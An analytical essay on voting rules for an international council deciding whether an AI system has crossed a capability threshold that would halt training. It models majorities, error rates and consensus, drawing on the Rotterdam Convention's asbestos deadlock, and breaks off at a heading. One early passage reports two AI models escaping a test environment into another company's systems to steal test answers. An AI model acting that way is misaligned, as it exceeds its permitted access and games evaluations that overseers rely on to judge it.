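# Voting rules for deciding that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

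## The decision and the states that would vote on it

An AI capability trigger is a level of ability that, once an AI system reaches it, sets off a stop or slowdown of AI training under an international agreement. States can adopt a trigger without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance. They agree on what level of ability would alarm them, and training continues until a system reaches it. Someone must then rule that the level has been reached. If the member states decide this by vote, the voting rule determines how quickly they can make the ruling and which states can block it. The United States and China, which have the most to lose from a stop or slowdown, also train the most capable systems.

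A *finding* is the formal decision that a system has reached the trigger, and a *halt* is the stop or slowdown that follows. The *council* is the body of member states that votes on the finding. A *leading developer state* is one whose companies or agencies train the most capable AI systems.

### Why someone has to rule

Suppose the threshold is that AI systems do most AI research without human help. This ability worries people because a system that can build a better system may shorten the wait for the next one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree on warning signs in advance. The first sign listed is rapid growth in autonomous AI research.

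The trigger's wording is hard to apply because "most" could refer to hours of work, lines of code, decisions, or the progress a laboratory would lose if it switched its AI systems off. One laboratory could reach the trigger on some of these measures and not on others in the same month. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company in that position could argue that it has not reached the trigger because its staff still choose the experiments and judge the results. A critic could reply that a person who approves a plan written by an AI contributes very little.

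The companies hold all of these measurements. In September, OpenAI published figures on how heavily its researchers use coding agents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes this as a transparency exercise that OpenAI thinks should eventually be mandatory. Publication is voluntary for now, and an outsider who doubts the figures has no others to check them against.

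A dispute of this kind has already happened, over a different threshold. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines a "Critical" capability level that requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this. Later, OpenAI was uncertain about an upcoming model, Astra, even though it had all the evidence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that Astra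 may meet the Critical level for cyberattack skills.

### Assessing, finding and ordering

A decision to stop training involves three acts that drafts often treat as one. Experts first assess the evidence and report what the system can do and how sure they are. Some authority then finds that these facts meet the agreement's trigger. Finally, someone orders the halt and specifies which training runs stop, for how long, and who checks compliance.

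In Wagman's formula, specified development steps slow or pause "when agreed indicators show" that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Two rival governments can interpret the same indicators differently, so a treaty would also have to specify whose interpretation counts. OpenAI's framework is more explicit about who decides, though it governs a single company. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

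Governments can also perform all three acts at once when they deal with their own firms. In the summer of 2026, US officials determined that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led to earlier restrictions on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan's July article describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. The policy restricted access to finished models but did not restrict training.

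A council of states has more reason to separate the finding from the halt, because linking them changes how members vote. If a finding automatically triggers a halt, a member that accepts the evidence but wants to avoid the halt has a motive to vote against the finding. A separate vote on the halt lets that member vote honestly on the evidence, but also gives it a second chance to block the halt. The voting rules discussed below are those for the finding.

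### Where matters stood in December 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

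Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, then slowed parts of their own work. On September 12, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access and the right to publish without its editorial control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the whole industry to slow down, as Nolan (2026) reported at the time in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes this more broadly, saying that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Altman dialled back OpenAI's development the same month. Anthropic did not disclose specific delays until November 30. It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier"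 before using that model in research on improving later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI reported on August 26 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and that its largest planned run of that type remained on hold. The Rundown AI (2026) noted that the company can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing has no set length and that a laboratory takes as long as it needs to reach a sensible standard of safety, whether it volunteers or someone compels it. So far the companies have volunteered, and each one judges its own models and can resume when it likes.

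Progress between governments has been slower. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Four days after the summit, six American companies signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"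 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as industry self-regulation.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the US-China channel or what would happen after an alert. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers the use of AI in war and does not limit training. The presidents should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on November 24 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres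 had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

No international body can currently make a finding that would halt AI training in the United States or China. The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence but cannot bind anyone, and the agreements that contain voting clauses are still drafts. National laws may come first. Lehane (2026) wrote in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules that depend on capability. Amodei's November proposals for US legislation include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

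### The two leading developer states

The United States leads in AI, followed by China, and both are far ahead of every other country. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put about 75% of the computing capacity in its data set in the United States and 15% in China, though the data set covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. Both counts predate the construction boom of 2026, so they indicate rough proportions but should not be used to fix votes in a treaty.

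More recent evidence is mixed. Axios noted in the summer that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap. But the United States still controls much of the supply of computing hardware. In November, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip, and Bessent thought China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". Bessent is not a neutral source, but his government writes the licensing rules.

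### A council of seven

The rules are easier to compare using a made-up council of seven states. A and B are the leading developer states, and the other five are C, D, E, F and G. Each state has one vote unless a rule gives it more or fewer.

The other five states should vote alongside A and B because they would share the harm if developers lost control of their systems. Including them also makes it possible to outvote A and B, and brings most of the problems that come with that possibility. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thought the United States and China were "all you'd need to begin with". But in a council of two, any majority above one half requires both members, so either can block any decision and there is no voting rule left to design.

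The *required majority* is the number or share of votes needed to pass a decision. In the example council of seven, a simple majority is four votes and a two-thirds majority is five, since two thirds of seven is 4.67. A *blocking minority* is any group large enough to prevent the required majority. With *n* members and *q* votes required, the smallest such group has *n* − *q* + 1 members.

| Votes required, out of seven | Smallest blocking minority | Can A and B block without help? |
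|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No, they need two more |
| 5 | 3 | No, they need one more |
| 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | Yes, and so can any single member |

A *veto* is the power of one named member to stop a decision alone. If A has a veto, A can block a finding that the other six members support. *Consensus* means adoption without a vote when no member present formally objects. It gives all seven members a similar power, but they must object openly to use it. Under consensus, B can let a finding pass by staying silent, without going on record as supporting it.

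*Abstention*, declining to vote either way, can decide whether a finding passes. Suppose C, D, E and F vote for a finding, A and B vote against, and G abstains. If the agreement requires two thirds of the votes cast, four out of six is enough and the finding passes. If it requires two thirds of all seven members, the finding needs five votes and fails. G's abstention has the same effect as a "no" under the second rule but isn't counted under the first. A state that depends on A for chips or security might welcome the second rule, because it could help A by abstaining instead of voting against a finding.

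The *default outcome* is what happens if the council does not decide. Under most conceivable drafts, training would continue, so a deadlock would favor whoever opposes a halt. Drafters could reverse the default, so that training above some limit stops on a fixed date unless the council approves it. The same three blocking votes would then keep the halt in place.

This council is unusual in how unevenly losses and information are divided among its members. A and B would lose far more from a halt than the other five. By Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth depends on those same shares. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes a full stop as "infeasible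 and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If the head of the company that has argued hardest for slowing down takes that view, a finding that leads to a complete stop will have little support in A.

A and B will not always vote together. If a company in A reaches the trigger first, B may welcome a finding that stops its rival, or may fear a halt that keeps B in second place. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and a vote alone cannot create that confidence.

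The remaining five states must judge systems they did not build, largely on test results from companies in A and B. Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has let in would help, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem only inside the laboratory, not between rival states. If A and B can block a finding that the threshold has been crossed, such a finding is unlikely just when a company in one of them is ahead and wants to keep going. If the five can outvote them, A can still decide how much evidence the five see before they vote.

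## Setting the majority by weighing missed triggers against false alarms

Like a medical test, a vote on whether an AI system has reached a trigger can go wrong in two ways. In a *miss*, a system has reached the trigger but the council makes no finding, so training continues. In a *false alarm*, the council makes a finding although no system has reached the trigger, and companies stop work unnecessarily. Requiring more votes, such as five instead of four, makes false alarms rarer but misses more common.

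### Calculating the two error rates

Take a council of *n* members in which a finding needs *k* yes votes. Let *p* be the chance that a member votes yes when a system has reached the trigger, and *f* the chance that a member votes yes when none has. If all members have the same *p* and *f* and judge independently, the chance of a correct finding, *D*, and the chance of a false alarm, *F*, are

$$D(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}, \qquad F(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}f^{j}(1-f)^{n-j}$$

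Each term is the probability of exactly *j* yes votes. The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose which *j* members vote yes, and the rest of the term is the probability of each such pattern of votes.

Suppose each member of the example council is right 80% of the time, so that *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, and when the trigger is real, each pattern of four yes votes and three no votes has a probability of about 0.0033. The probability of exactly four yes votes is therefore 0.115. Adding the probabilities of five, six and seven yes votes gives a 0.967 probability of at least four.

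| Votes required, out of seven | True trigger found | False alarm | True trigger found if A and B always vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.005 | 0.328 |
| 6 | 0.577 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.00001 | 0 |

Requiring a fifth vote cuts false alarms from one in 30 to about one in 200, but raises misses from one in 30 to about one in seven. Requiring seven votes instead of five removes only the remaining half-percent risk of a false alarm, but makes the council miss four out of five true triggers.

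These rates are for a single vote. If members could call a vote every month and their errors were independent each time, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would be 0.33 under the four-vote rule and 0.05 under the five-vote rule. A clause that lets members call votes freely should therefore require a higher majority than one that allows a vote only after experts have reported.

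### Letting the costs pick the number

To choose *k*, a drafter needs three more quantities: the probability before the vote that a system has reached the trigger (the prior, π), the cost of a miss (*M*) and the cost of a false alarm (*L*). The expected cost of a rule is

$$\pi M\,(1-D(k)) + (1-\pi)L\,F(k)$$

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) combines these quantities into one ratio, κ = (1 − π)*L* / (π*M*). A high κ means that false alarms are the bigger worry, either because each one does a lot of harm or because true triggers are rare.

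Raising the requirement from *k* votes to *k* + 1 changes the result only when exactly *k* members vote yes, so the drafter has to decide whether exactly *k* yes votes are enough evidence to act on. In the example council, exactly four yes votes are 4 times as likely when the trigger is real as when it is not. This ratio rises to 64 for five yes votes and 1,024 for six. The council should require the smallest number of yes votes for which the ratio is at least κ.

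| κ | Best required majority, out of seven |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 4 | 4 |
| 4 to 64 | 5 |
| 64 to 1,024 | 6 |
| Above 1,024 | 7 |

Suppose the prior is one in ten. If the two errors are equally bad, κ is 9 and the council should require five votes. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, κ drops to 0.45 and four votes are enough. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, κ is 90 and the council should require six. State A, whose companies would bear the halt, and state C, whose companies would not, could agree on the evidence and still ask for different majorities because they weigh the errors differently. An expert assessment before the vote can also change the required majority by raising the prior. With a prior of one half and equally harmful errors, κ is 1 and four votes are enough.

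A narrow vote is much weaker evidence than the rule's average reliability suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right, once the votes are counted, as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*), where *d* is the winning margin. In the example council, this is 0.8 for a 4–3 split, no better than one member alone, and 0.985 for a 5–2 split. Those figures average over majorities for and against a finding. If the prior probability that the trigger is real is one in ten, a 4–3 vote in favor raises it to only 31%, while a 5–2 vote raises it to 88%.

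Nobody can measure *M* and *L* for a halt in AI training, but a rough estimate may still be better than defaulting to a simple majority. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking code and verifying facts. They set the required majority using half of the items and tested it on the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the majority by weighing the losses from the two kinds of error lowered this to 52.50, and also allowing for errors that the models shared lowered it to 50.77. The study supports the method more than any particular number, because it tested language models rather than governments, and a council may never learn whether its finding was right.

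### When A and B always vote no

All these figures hold only if every member votes on the evidence. If A and B always vote no, all the yes votes must come from the other five. The probability of detection then falls to 0.737 under the four-vote rule and 0.328 under the five-vote rule, and a finding is impossible under a six-vote rule. The probability of a false alarm also falls, to 0.007 under the four-vote rule, but this is a bad trade unless false alarms are very harmful.

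A drafter who expects two certain no votes should require one vote fewer than the cost table gives. For κ between 0.25 and 4, that means three votes of seven, which would detect a true trigger with probability 0.942 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.058. States would struggle to defend a rule that lets three members outvote four. Removing A and B from the vote would give the same probabilities with an ordinary majority of three out of five. If a finding instead stood unless members rejected it, A and B would need other members' votes to block it.

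A and B may also oppose each other. If a company in A is ahead and A alone always votes no, the four-vote rule still detects a true trigger with probability 0.901. If B also always votes yes to stop its rival, only three of the other five voters need to vote yes. The probability of detection is then 0.942, but the probability of a false alarm rises to 0.058.

### A test of seven designs

Torgeir Aambø of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied the same formulas to a military decision in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026). In the paper's hypothetical case, four allied states jointly own a deterrent and must vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. Retaliating against a real attacker corresponds to a correct finding, and retaliating by mistake to a false alarm.

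Aambø compared seven ways of dividing a total weight of four votes among the members, in 14 settings with different values of *p* and *f*. For each design, he plotted the probability of correct retaliation against the probability of mistaken retaliation at every possible threshold. The area under that curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect rule and 0.5 for guessing. He also calculated the largest gap between the two probabilities, known as Youden's *J*.

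| Design | Weights | Mean AUC | Mean best *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.932 | 0.807 |
| Technology | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.931 | 0.802 |
| Two blocs | 1.3, 1.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.929 | 0.807 |
| Frontline state | 1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Geography | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Veto | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| Dictator | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.719 | 0.566 |

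Equal votes came first, and the dictator design, in which one state decides alone, came last by a wide margin. The top three designs scored too closely to rank reliably from 14 hand-picked settings. In one setting, where the members with the most weight were also the most accurate, the geography design beat equal votes. When Aambø reversed the accuracies, the dictator design did worse than guessing. Extra weight helps only if the drafter knows in advance which members will judge best.

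The best threshold for equal votes was two of four, which Aambø calls majority rule, though it is only half. Leaving out one nearly random setting, this rule caught about 92% of real attacks and led to mistaken retaliation about 12% of the time. The 12% rate looks high for a nuclear alliance. It follows from the choice of *J*, which fixes κ at 1 by counting both errors equally. Heavier penalties for mistaken retaliation would favor a stricter rule.

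The threshold is also low because the members were cautious, and in most of the settings they missed real attacks more often than they reported false ones. Members of an AI council could be similarly cautious. If each of seven members votes yes 60% of the time for a true trigger and 10% of the time otherwise, a four-vote rule detects only 71% of true triggers. A three-vote rule detects 90%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

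Aambø's model also includes the attacker's calculation. An attacker that gains *B* if the allies do nothing and loses *C* if they retaliate will attack when the chance of retaliation is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). A company deciding whether to train past a trigger could make the same calculation. Under the example council's four-vote rule, the gain would have to be 29 times the loss from being caught for training to be worthwhile. If the rule required all seven votes, a gain of a little over a quarter of that loss would be enough.

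Aambø assumes that members' signals are independent and that each member votes according to its signal. He calls independence highly unlikely in practice. The signal also combines what a state believes with how willing it is to retaliate, so a well-informed but reluctant state looks the same in the model as a poorly informed one.

### Why more voters may not mean better findings

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and that their errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.896 in a group of three, 0.942 in a group of five, and 0.967 in a group of seven. If each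 voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

The weak assumption is that voters' errors are independent. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same witness reports or learned the same methods. A secret ballot does not prevent this. Members of an AI council would mostly depend on the same companies' test results, so a misleading result would mislead all of them.

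One standard way to model this, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) discusses, is to add an outside opinion leader that sways individual votes. Suppose the leader is a laboratory's report that is right 80% of the time, and that in half of all cases all seven members follow it. The four-vote rule then has a detection rate of 0.883 and a false-alarm rate of 0.117. Requiring all seven votes cuts detection to 0.505 but lowers false alarms only to 0.100. If the members voted independently, the false-alarm rate under the seven-vote rule would be about one in 78,000. If they always follow the report, every rule from one vote to seven has the same rates as the report, 0.8 for detection and 0.2 for false alarms.

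Adding states to the council does not fix this. Li and Hai found substantial shared error even between language models from different developers. At the levels they measured, if each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among unlimited voters would still have between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error rate. Separate access to the systems would help more than extra seats, since two teams running their own tests can make different mistakes. Discussion before the vote makes members' errors more alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it usually improves each member's judgment too, so its overall effect is harder to judge.

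National interest also undermines the independence of votes. If C and D both depend on A for chips, their votes may move together regardless of the evidence. A yes vote against A's own company would be strong evidence if it came from A, which loses by casting it, but weak evidence if it came from B. *When consensus acquits* analyzes courts in which someone may have captured the judges, and concludes that an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the judges are unanimous. The ancient Jewish Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had voted to convict. For an AI council, unanimous rejection of a finding would be more worrying than unanimous approval, because successful pressure from A would also produce a unanimous rejection.

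### Voting against one's own evidence

Even members who want only a correct finding may not vote honestly. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that strategic jurors can convict innocent defendants more often under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

A vote matters only when it changes the result. Under a seven-of-seven rule, G's vote does so only if the other six members have all voted yes. Suppose G's own evidence suggests that no system has reached the trigger, but the other six are each right 80% of the time and voted honestly. If all six voted yes, the combined evidence, including G's, favors a true trigger by 1,024 to 1, so G votes yes.

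If every member reasons like this, six yes votes no longer represent six independent readings of the evidence. Suppose the prior is one half and missed triggers and false alarms carry equal weight. At the point where no member can do better by changing its own vote, members of the example council whose evidence points against a finding vote yes about 68% of the time. A unanimity rule then finds a true trigger with probability 0.628 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.125. The four-vote rule does better on both counts, at 0.967 and 0.033. Enlarging the council would push the false-alarm rate under unanimity towards 0.16.

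This result holds only if members share the same goal, hold private evidence that they do not discuss, treat the vote as final, and do not fear false alarms too much. In the example council, honest voting under seven of seven is stable once κ reaches 1,024, the same value at which the cost table recommends seven votes. The same holds for the other rows, so members have no reason to vote against their evidence when the required majority suits the costs. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that unanimity performs much better when jurors can talk to each other and a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal.

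States on a council would certainly talk, and they could vote again later, so Coughlan's conditions fit them better. But A and B would not share the others' goal, and A might hide evidence during the discussion. The argument that voters rarely think strategically because one vote almost never decides the outcome is much weaker for a council of seven than for an electorate of millions. Under the four-vote rule, an honest council member casts the deciding vote about 8% of the time.

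### The cost of getting agreement

The error rates don't include the effort of collecting the votes. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put that effort at the center of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. In their account, someone choosing a voting rule faces external costs, which are the losses that other people's decisions will impose on the chooser, and decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as the required majority rises, and reach zero at unanimity because the chooser can then block anything harmful. Decision costs rise with the required majority. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

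The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply as the required majority nears unanimity. If a seven-member panel needs four votes for a finding and C asks for too much in return for its support, the others can turn to D. If it needs six and A has already refused, every remaining member's vote is essential, so each can demand concessions. If an AI threshold has in fact been crossed, the trigger is missed for as long as this bargaining delays the finding.

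Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this trade-off to states and find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They call the losses of outvoted members exploitation costs. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), Posner and Sykes also consider how unequally members gain and lose and how heavily members discount the future, and they predict that groups of similar states will accept lower majorities. The example council's members are very dissimilar, which points towards a high majority.

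Unlike Buchanan and Tullock's chooser, A and B can make a good guess in advance about who will be in the deciding group, because they know that any halt would fall mainly on their own companies. Their position resembles another case in the chapter, where a collective decision could take away someone's existing property rights. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a person facing such a loss may rationally refuse any rule short of near-unanimity and tolerate the harm from other people's unregulated behavior. A and B could likewise stay out of an agreement that lets four or five states stop their training, even if those states would usually be right.

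## Choosing between consensus and a counted vote

A state that expects to lose from a decision will usually ask for consensus. Buchanan and Tullock's argument predicts that A and B would demand near-unanimity, which consensus would give them. How often consensus fails depends on the number of members and how likely each one is to object. If each member of the example council has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the council reaches consensus 48% of the time. A five-vote rule would pass the same finding 97% of the time. If each member of a 167-member treaty had a 2% chance of objecting, again independently, the members would reach consensus only about 3% of the time.

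The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has 167 members and decides by consensus which substances to add to its list. The Stockholm Convention, on chemicals that persist in the environment, allows a vote when consensus fails. In both, a committee of experts recommends a substance and a conference of the member states decides. The two conventions have mostly the same members, and their conferences have met together since 2013.

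### Twenty years of chrysotile asbestos

Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention requires exporters to share information about it and lets importing countries decide whether to accept it, but does not ban it. The treaty's Chemical Review Committee recommends listing a chemical when countries in two regions have restricted it and their notifications meet the treaty's criteria.

In February 2005 the committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, a carcinogen that manufacturers mix into cement. The Rotterdam Convention's official record, *Chrysotile asbestos*, shows that nine conferences considered it between 2006 and 2023 and none agreed to list it. A tenth also failed to agree in May 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference has accepted since 2006 that chrysotile meets the listing criteria.

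Canada, a longtime producer, led the opposition at first. In 2006 it argued that the conference was a body for policy decisions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 10 October 2006*, 2006). Two years later Russia argued that nobody had proved chrysotile causes cancer and that 60,000 jobs depended on it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 28 October 2008*, 2008). In 2011 a UN spokesman named several of the objectors (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* listed seven in 2013, and a press release carried by the Rotterdam Convention Alliance (2015), a campaign group, named seven mostly familiar ones.

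| Conference | States named as objecting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| 2008 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam | Insurance Journal |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe | The Irish Times |
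| 2015 | Cuba, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Rotterdam Convention Alliance |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia, Zimbabwe | Allan and colleagues |

Some of these lists are probably incomplete. NTUC Phl's *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list*, from a trade union site, also includes Canada among the countries that blocked listing in 2008. It reports that Russia and India still objected at the 2017 conference, while Pakistan and Cuba no longer did. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 conferences postponed the decision again.

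Some objectors changed their minds. Canada stopped blocking in 2013, and Iran spoke in favor of listing in 2025. But each change helped only if no new objector replaced the old one. Belarus, which had just joined the treaty when the 2025 conference opened, objected at its first opportunity. Zimbabwe asked only for a delay until new evidence came in, which may be why one later count for that year gives six opponents. Under consensus, a request for delay has the same effect as an objection.

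In 2025 Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan opposed listing chrysotile and openly cited its importance to their economies, and an employers' group from Kazakhstan spoke of jobs in the cement industry. Thirty-three states and the European Union spoke for listing. Counting the EU as its 27 members, about 90% of the states that took a position supported listing, well above the three quarters that the Stockholm Convention requires. States that stayed silent might have voted differently.

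The objectors had agreed, or at least let the conference agree, that the evidence met the treaty's test, but then refused to agree to the listing. A council on AI could split the same way if it votes separately on the finding and the halt. Leaving the question open can also do harm. Some unions told the 2025 conference that the asbestos industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as proof that people can use it safely. An AI company could similarly cite the absence of a finding as evidence that its system has not reached the trigger, even if the council made no finding because one member objected.

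Consensus can still work when the objectors' problem has a solution. In 2025 the Rotterdam conference listed two pesticides, fenthion and carbosulfan, after ten years of deadlock. Countries that used them had been blocking the listings, partly because farmers had few other ways of controlling quelea birds, which eat crops. Delegates wondered whether technical help with alternatives had changed some minds. The conference deferred the other eight chemicals on its agenda to its next meeting, and producer countries had blocked almost all of them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). A state that leads in AI development is more like a producer country than one whose farmers need a substitute, and advice or modest aid will not make up for losing its lead.

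### Trying to add a vote

Supporters of listing have tried for years to change the Rotterdam rule. In 2008 delegates discussed a separate annex for chemicals on which they had failed to reach consensus. Norway and Brazil wanted to keep consensus, and the United States and Russia indicated that abandoning it might jeopardise their ratification of the treaty. The EU suggested listing disputed chemicals in the main annex with a delayed start. Several delegates noted that the conference would still need consensus to list them.

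In 2016, twelve African states proposed amending Article 22 of the Rotterdam Convention, which requires consensus, so that 75% of voting members could add a chemical. ITUC, the international trade union confederation, reported that the International Chrysotile Association was lobbying against the proposal. The conference discussed it in 2017 without finishing, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

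The third attempt came closest to succeeding. Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to list. Mali later withdrew, and a dozen other states joined the proposal. According to the sponsors' brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023), only states that ratified the change would take part, and they could list a chemical by a three-quarters vote. A state that objected could therefore stay out of the new annex and continue as before.

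In May 2023 Nigeria called for a vote on this proposal. Adding the annex itself required three quarters of the parties present and voting. Of 132 parties, 92 voted yes, seven short of the 99 needed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) describes how Russia twice appealed against holding the vote. Both appeals failed, but each required a secret ballot, and the process took hours.

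The 40 parties that voted no far outnumbered the handful that had been objecting to chrysotile. The ballot was secret, so nobody can tell why each party voted as it did, but many of the 40 had probably never objected to listing asbestos. A state may support every listing currently proposed and still want to keep its veto in case a chemical it exports is proposed later. If states accept consensus at the start of an AI agreement, intending to loosen it later, they will have to persuade members that have since learned how useful a veto is.

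A less prominent dispute concerns the conference's general rules of procedure. Rule 45 requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus. A further clause would allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but it has remained in square brackets, which means the parties never adopted it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 May 2017* (2017) records a decision to leave the brackets in place. In 2023 Canada and Colombia wanted to remove them, while China thought the conference had more urgent business (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). The 2025 conference postponed the question to the next meeting. Removing the brackets would still not allow a vote on listing chrysotile, because the clause applies "unless otherwise provided by the Convention" (as quoted by the Rotterdam Convention), and Article 22 provides otherwise.

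In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed instead that the conference could close an item and drop it from the agenda after three ordinary meetings without a result. Chrysotile would have left the agenda long ago under that rule. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. The rule would have turned a temporary block into a permanent rejection, and a drafter who wants to limit repeated votes on an AI trigger should be careful not to create the same effect by accident.

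### The treaty that can vote

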